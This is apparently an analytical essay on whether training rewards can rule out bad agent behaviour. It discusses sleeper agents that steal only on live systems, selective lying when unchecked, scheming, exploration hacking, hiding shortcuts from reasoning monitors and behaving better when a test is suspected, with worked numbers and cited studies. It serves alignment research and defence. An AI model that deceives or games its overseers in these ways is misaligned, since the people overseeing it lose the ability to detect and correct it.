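The results so far can support opposite conclusions about whether the right reward can exclude a bad behaviour. One is that it can, because a trainer can make any bad behaviour earn less than some alternative, and training finds whatever earns the most. The other is that no reward can, because an agent that misbehaves only where it never receives a reward earns as much as one that never misbehaves.

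Suppose a company trains an agent in a sandbox, a copy of its computer systems with no connection to the outside world, and then deploys the agent on the live systems. In both, the agent can do its task honestly or steal passwords. The trainer gives rewards only in the sandbox, with 1 for doing the task honestly and −10 for stealing passwords.

| Policy | In the sandbox | On live systems | Reward per sandbox task |
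|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Works | Works | 1 |
| Thief | Steals | Steals | −10 |
| Sleeper | Works | Steals | 1 |

The hopeful argument holds for Thief but not for Sleeper. By the equal-visits principle, Honest and Sleeper tie under every reward the trainer could give in the sandbox, so none of those rewards excludes Sleeper.

### What each argument takes for granted

The hopeful argument assumes that the trainer can detect theft wherever it might happen. The company could come closer to this by also rewarding work on the live systems, but then it would have to run a half-trained agent on them. The argument also assumes that training reaches an optimum, which it may not, because models seldom learn successful behaviours they never happen to try, and dominated strategies can survive when several agents learn together. With a penalty for departing from the reference model, no finite reward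 reduces a behaviour's probability to exactly zero.

The sceptical argument assumes that the agent can tell the sandbox from the live systems. If it can't, no policy can steal in only one of them, and a penalty in the sandbox excludes theft everywhere. The argument also assumes that telling them apart takes no extra computation. If Sleeper needs more computation to check where it is, Honest is strictly better, for the same reason that honest work was better than hidden sabotage. But this protection is weak, since a capable model may recognise the sandbox just by reading its task.

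Even when these assumptions hold, the doubtful argument proves only that Sleeper ties with Honest. An agent that works normally in the sandbox and answers in rhyme on the live systems also ties with Honest, and nobody expects training to produce one. To worry about Sleeper in particular, we need some reason to think training would produce it.

The trainer can't exclude Sleeper, but may still have very good odds of avoiding it if the starting model rarely picks it. A starting model might pick Honest with probability 90 per cent, Thief with 9.9 per cent and Sleeper with 0.1 per cent. Under the exponential formula from the section on existing models, with a penalty strength of 1, training on the rewards in the table almost eliminates Thief and leaves Honest at 99.89 per cent and Sleeper at 0.11 per cent. Honest is still 900 times as likely as Sleeper because the two earn equal rewards, so training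 leaves their ratio unchanged, as it did for honest repairs and rewritten tests.

Unlike a lottery over separate policies, a neural network uses the same weights in both places, so an update after a sandbox task also changes what the agent does on the live systems. Penalising theft in the sandbox might teach the agent not to steal at all, or it might teach the agent to recognise sandboxes and avoid stealing only there. The outcome depends on what the network already does, which rules it can represent easily and the order in which it learns things, none of which are in the return formula.

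### Excluding forbidden actions at the lowest cost

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the hopeful argument. A designer lists the admissible actions for each state. A policy is admissible if it takes only listed actions in the states it reaches. The agent may adopt any deterministic policy whose score is less than ε below the best, where the score is the return multiplied by 1 − γ. The designer starts from an original reward R̄ and looks for a new reward R under which every policy the agent might adopt is admissible.

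Many rewards may do this, so the designer picks the one that makes

‖R̄ − R‖₂ − λ · (the agent's score under R̄)

as small as possible, assuming that the agent adopts the worst policy it might. The first term is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the reward. The number λ sets how much the designer cares about the original task.

This problem has a solution if any admissible policy exists. The designer can always choose rewards that make one admissible policy strictly best, as with Tamper earlier, and then multiply those rewards until its lead over every other policy exceeds ε.

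Finding a low-cost reward is much harder. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even when λ is zero, it is NP-hard to distinguish a problem that the designer can solve at cost ξ from one that costs more than ξ · √((|S| · |A|)^(1−p)), for any fixed p between 0 and 1. So unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost within that factor of the minimum, and the factor is close to √(|S| · |A|) when p is close to 0. The problem is hard because there may be exponentially many admissible policies, and the designer has to work out which of them can be promoted at the lowest cost.

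The problem becomes easy when actions don't affect which state comes next. Suppose that in some state, rewriting the tests originally earns 3, an honest repair earns 2 and asking for help earns 0, and only rewriting is forbidden. If ε is 0.2 and the agent is always in this state, the smallest sufficient change lowers the reward for rewriting to 2.4 and raises the reward for repair to 2.6. In general, the reward for repair must exceed the reward for rewriting by ε divided by the share of time the agent spends in the state, so if the agent is there only 1 per cent of the time, the difference must be 20.

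For safety, the hardness result is a smaller limitation than the definition of an admissible policy. A company that badly wants to prevent theft can accept a large change to the reward. But the definition allows any action in states the policy never reaches, so Sleeper counts as admissible if the designer's model of the environment contains only the sandbox. The theorem supports the hopeful argument only if the designer can list the forbidden actions, recognise them whenever they occur and describe every situation the agent will meet.

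### Motivations that earn the same reward

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask what kind of agent to expect when several kinds earn equally high rewards. They attribute a model's behaviour to "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions. On this view, we should expect the patterns whose actions cause training to strengthen them.

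One way to find such patterns is to draw a graph of causes and effects. For a coding agent, arrows might run from its actions to the tests it passes and the score a reward model gives it, and from both of these to its reward. Another arrow would run from the reward to influence over how the agent behaves after deployment. In this model, a motivation for some result is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to that result. Three kinds of motivation can lead to the highest possible reward.

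| Motivation | What it aims for | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence over deployed behaviour for its own sake | Often continues to do whatever seems likely to be reinforced |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that it can pursue only if training preserves it | Seeks long-term power |
| Kludge | A patchwork of narrow aims that together earn full reward | Depends on the aims |

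A fitness-seeker that cares about reward passes tests because that raises its reward. A schemer that wants, say, as many paperclips as possible in the distant future passes the same tests so that the company will deploy it. A kludge might combine a liking for passed tests with a habit of writing in the style the reward model prefers. These agents can behave identically in training and differently afterwards, just as the robot could have learned to favour either the mailroom or the left door.

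The table leaves out an agent that does what its developers intend. If some tests contain errors, an agent that games them gets more reward than one that writes correct code, so flawed rewards work against the intended motivation. Developers can try to fix the rewards, or they can change the instructions during training to permit the rewarded behaviour, which researchers call inoculation prompting. An agent can then game the tests without disobeying its instructions.

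Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, with reward as the evidence. When motivations earn equal reward, the outcome depends on the prior, a term they use loosely for every influence apart from reward. Some of these influences favour scheming and others count against it. A single goal that applies everywhere may take less of the network to represent than a patchwork of habits. But habits are quicker, and a schemer has to do the extra work of connecting each task to its distant goal. A schemer that never needs that reasoning during training might lose it and come to want reward for its own sake. The number of possible goals may favour scheming, because far more long-term goals could motivate it than there are ways to seek fitness. One reader replied that such a count means nothing without evidence about which goals neural networks tend to learn. This seems right, since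 there are also far more ways to answer in rhyme on live systems than to be Honest, and that doesn't make rhyming likely.

The model assumes that the order of events in training doesn't matter much. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that it might. An agent that tries a clumsy trick early and gets caught may never try a subtler version that would have earned more. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an example of training runs that diverge. Zhong trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times for 600 steps, using the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose its own rewards. Some runs ended with a model that claimed human-like feelings, another with one that professed loyalty to the Party, and others with streams of hyphenated nonsense. But the experiment doesn't show how far runs drift apart under one fixed reward, because each model chose its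 own rewards and these diverged too.

### Why some traits spread

Recent work has begun to measure how reward and starting point combine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics. Its formula for how much weight a behaviour gains from one batch of training is

gain = constant × share of attempts showing the behaviour × their average advantage,

where the advantage is how far an attempt's reward exceeds that of other attempts at the same task. As in Geodesic's model, the more common of two equally good behaviours gains more. The developers found that behaviour before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to behaviour afterwards, but that the shares could change dramatically. Using the starting share and the advantage together gave better predictions. For a behaviour that training never brings out, such as Sleeper's theft, the formula predicts no direct gain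 or loss.

A trait can still spread without earning anything itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and growth / average growth.

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. The trainer doesn't reward flattery itself, but the flattering answers happen to be more accurate, so they earn 0.6 on average while the rest earn 0.4. If each answer's share grows in proportion to its reward, the increase in flattery equals the covariance between flattery and reward, 0.05, divided by the average reward, 0.5. This is 0.1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

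The paper first checks the equation on a small artificial policy for which the researchers could calculate everything exactly. They rewarded a hidden quality of each action and gave the actions a separate trait correlated with it. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, closely following the equation. Such a correlation could make training favour Sleeper over Honest, or the reverse, even though the two tie on reward. If the habits behind careful sandbox work usually come with a habit of checking for supervision, rewarding the work will also strengthen the checking.

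*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a broader framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Simple arithmetic shows one way this could happen. Suppose a company splits 10,000 updates evenly among its training environments. With ten environments, a habit that helps in only one of them gets 1,000 updates, while a strategy that helps in all of them gets 10,000. With 1,000 environments, the narrow habit gets only ten updates, while the general strategy still gets all 10,000. A general strategy that starts out rare may therefore need a certain variety of environments before it can overtake the narrow habits. Working out what the grader wants helps in every environment,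 but so does following the instructions carefully, as long as the rewards match the instructions.

### Penalties for getting caught

A more pessimistic argument applies to rewards that depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and its results. The trainer can penalise only the lies it catches, so in effect it penalises getting caught. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to lie and the trainer checks 95 of them. An undetected lie earns the agent a reward of 1, and a detected lie earns it −10.

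| Policy | Total reward, compared with honesty |
|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 |
| Always lie | 5 − 950 = −945 |
| Lie only when nobody will check | 5 |

Unlike Sleeper, which only ties with the honest agent, the agent that lies selectively earns more, so this reward excludes honesty. Some alignment researchers expect training to strengthen this selective habit until the agent generally wants to break rules whenever it is safe to do so. They add that secretly gathering money and computing power would help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable agent would want to do that too if it were sure of getting away with it. Their argument is mainly about future systems that learn as flexibly as human brains do, but they would extend it to language models whose abilities come mostly from reinforcement learning rather than from text.

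One reply is that the checks can be imperfect as long as the agent can't systematically exploit the gaps. The example supports this up to a point. If the agent can't be sure when the trainer will check, lying is worthwhile only when it thinks its chance of escaping detection is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. With a penalty of 100, the threshold rises to about 99 per cent. Oversight could also improve along with the agent, with people supervising the first AI system and then using each trustworthy system to help supervise the next. Defenders of the pessimistic argument accept that good checks may stop an agent from behaving dangerously, but claim that it would still want to.

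Critics also note that trainers reward what happens within a limited time. A plan to gather power is rewarded only if it works before the reward is given, and most training tasks today are too short for that. Others reply that agents may plan beyond the period of their rewards, as a ten-year-old can have a thirty-year career plan. This example shows that such planning is possible, but not that this kind of training tends to produce it.

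Developers can plant fake opportunities to misbehave, such as an exposed password, and penalise the agent for taking them. A network with no prior wish to misbehave might learn from this simply to leave passwords alone. Pessimists compare the method to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. The prisoner still wants to leave, and he will go if a riot opens the gates. But he wanted to leave before anyone punished him, and whether the network starts with such a wish is the point in dispute.

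The least certain step in the argument is the one from small undetected lies to a general wish to escape control. A reward that favours selective lying in training doesn't determine what the agent will do in situations unlike training. But the first step, to selective lying, requires only a flawed check and an agent that can predict that check, and both are common.

### Training against scheming

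Companies can also train models specifically not to scheme. This training can fail in several ways, which violate different premises of the hopeful argument.

Anti-scheming training may use examples that are too narrow, so that the model behaves better only on those examples. Later training may also undo the improvement. As an invented example, suppose anti-scheming training lowers the log-odds of hiding a failure by 5, and each later batch of rewards for finished tasks raises them by 0.01. After 500 batches, the model is back where it started. Similarly, if a trading firm runs a workshop on obeying the law and then pays bonuses on profits alone, the workshop's effect may fade. To prevent this, the firm has to keep up the pressure to obey the law for as long as traders earn bonuses.

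The grader that looks for scheming may also miss some cases. A model asked for market research might learn to replace obvious fabrications with real citations that don't quite support its claims. A model that already has aims of its own might recognise that it is being trained and hide those aims.

A reply to this argument distinguishes two ways a model might hide a dangerous behaviour, which call for different remedies. The model might avoid trying actions that would earn reward so that training never strengthens them, which researchers call exploration hacking. This breaks the premise that training finds the behaviour that earns the most reward, so trainers could respond by supplying examples of the missing actions. Or the model might behave well during training because it knows it is being trained. In that case the premise still holds, since the model does earn the highest reward.

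In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested anti-scheming training by teaching OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly in a test (Schoen et al., 2025). Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

However, the model often remarked in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it acted covertly less often when it thought so. That makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model acts covertly in 0.1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 3 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 90 per cent of the time during evaluations, the measured rate is about 0.4 per cent. If it suspects one only 10 per cent of the time in ordinary use, the rate there is about 2.7 per cent.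 A large fall in the measured rate could therefore accompany a much smaller fall in ordinary use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) adds that this training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

Penalising the evidence of a behaviour can make the behaviour harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write while they reason.

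Taking a shortcut and writing about it are separate actions, and the penalty lowered the reward for writing about it. Taking the shortcut silently then achieved the same result with a smaller penalty, so the model need not have intended to hide anything.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model whose goal is to satisfy the grader behaves just like one whose goal is to help. Højmark and colleagues tell the two apart by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

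In one experiment, two copies of a model were each trained on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. Documents were used instead of prompt instructions because models can treat an instruction about the grader as a test. In one transcript, a model chose what users wanted on the grounds that graders would reward it.

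The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models came from an earlier and a later point in a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

| Point in training | Documents say grader rewards finishing | Documents say grader rewards honesty |
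|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second experiment makes it less likely that the later model had simply become better at absorbing documents of any kind. The documents described preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and the researchers measured the effect across 14 evaluations. The influence of the grader's supposed preferences generally grew during training, while comparisons between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

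Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The open model gpt-oss-120b initially shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 33 percentage points on average. After training that rewarded cheating on tests, it shifted by 86 points. This supports part of the pessimistic argument, since learning to cheat in one way made the model more sensitive to graders in general.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open language model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such increase. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking.

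There is also direct evidence of good behaviour spreading beyond its training examples. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) followed up an OpenAI study that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. After 100 steps of training, the open model GPT-OSS-20B showed more of these traits in subjects it hadn't trained on. It also did better on separate alignment tests and was more resistant to prompts that told it to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker on other models, perhaps because of the quality of the training data or because newer models had less room to improve. Like the anti-scheming results, these come from tests, so some of the gains could come from the model recognising that it is being tested.

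### Training on more situations

The most obvious remedy for Sleeper is to make the sandbox more varied and more like the live systems. This better supports the hopeful argument's assumption that training covers the situations that matter. It also weakens the doubtful argument, because the agent finds it harder to tell whether it is in the sandbox or a live system.

If an agent completes 10,000 randomly chosen tasks without a theft, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of theft on tasks chosen the same way is below about 0.03 per cent. But this limit does not apply to tasks that the company would never have chosen. If the agent steals only when it sees a particular system that the sandbox lacks, widening its training from 10,000 sandbox tasks to a million would not reveal this.

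Training on a wider range of tasks also does little against an agent that wants to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that an agent that correctly predicts what the grader wants will do well on each new task, so training won't weaken that motive. Apollo Research predicts that variety may even favour such an agent. Variety helps most when the added tasks have accurate rewards and include some where the obvious way to please a grader is not what the developers want and the trainer can tell the difference.

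### Better measurement

With better graders, the assumption that bad behaviour earns less reward holds again. If the trainer checks all 100 cases in the lying example, there are none left where a lie would go undetected, so honesty is optimal.

Developers also use measurements to decide which models to deploy. A test kept out of training can reveal a problem, but once developers train against it, a good result may mean only that the model has learned to pass it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated environment. A model that seeks only immediate reward should accept, while one that seeks deployment should refuse, because accepting would reveal that it is willing to do harm.

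Selecting models with such a test changes which problems remain. Suppose that out of 100 candidate models, 70 are well-intentioned, 20 seek reward and 10 are schemers, and that the test catches 90 per cent of the reward-seekers and none of the others. Of the 82 models that pass, 12 are bad, so the share of bad models falls from 30 to about 15 per cent. But ten of those 12 are schemers, compared with ten of the original 30. Although the test is still worth running, there is a danger that developers will keep selecting or retraining until no model fails it, and then treat that as proof that the models are safe.

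Redwood Research describes a "triple bind" for a company whose models keep failing. The company can deploy a model it knows has problems, train against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors. Better measurement doesn't remove the commercial pressure to take one of the first two options.

### Rewards for internal states

Honest and Sleeper tie because the trainer rewards only behaviour, and they behave the same way in the sandbox. They may still differ internally, and if the trainer could tell from the network's activations that Sleeper was checking for supervision, it could penalise the checking and break the tie. This remedy directly targets the central premise of the doubtful argument.

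Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that reading activations instead of behaviour may have an advantage, because a model can choose what it writes but may have no deliberate control over the low-level details of its computations. They also warn that such methods could fail in a less intelligent way, if training changes the activations just enough to pass the detector without changing the behaviour.

A version of the pessimistic argument about lying also applies to penalties on activations. Critics have observed that penalising activations that look deceptive only penalises the deceptive activations that the detector recognises. Defenders of these penalties partly agree, and they don't claim that rewards on internal states are safe in general. Google's training run gives reason for caution, because a penalty on the model's reasoning changed what the reasoning revealed. Written reasoning is an output,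 though, so the result doesn't show how much a similar penalty would change what activations reveal. A company can avoid some of the risk by using a detector only to audit models, not to train them, but then the detector no longer breaks the tie.

Rewarding the steps of a task instead of its outcome is a milder change that gives an agent less reason to care about outcomes the trainer can't check. Mallen and Shlegeris note that this doesn't make schemers less likely, since a schemer will take whatever steps earn approval.

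### Choosing a better starting point

When two policies earn equal reward, the starting model can determine which one training produces, so a company might try to remove unwanted behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. The simplest method is to delete bad examples from the supervised training data, which consists of worked answers that the model learns to imitate.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that filtering training data to remove an unwanted behaviour often works surprisingly poorly. They studied traits of a version of Google's Gemini trained only on worked answers, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. Both traits seemed to come largely from the older model that had written the answers. For some small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed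 the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda don't yet know which features of the remaining data carried the trait.

So a company may do better to use a different teacher to write the examples than to search them for faults. It still has to find a teacher without the unwanted trait, which also requires a way to recognise the trait.

### What training cannot supply

Each of these remedies needs information that the reward can't provide. Someone has to decide which actions count as theft, predict what the live systems will contain, keep some tests out of training, and judge whether the model recognised them. Using more computing power for training doesn't replace any of this, and if a check is flawed, it may only make the agent better at finding the flaw.

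The company can also limit the harm if it is wrong about the agent, by watching the agent's work on the live systems and stopping it when something looks suspicious. This can work without changing what the agent would like to do. The strongest protection in the password example is to never give the agent access to the passwords on the live systems. If it also can't break in, Sleeper can't steal them, regardless of how the agent was rewarded.
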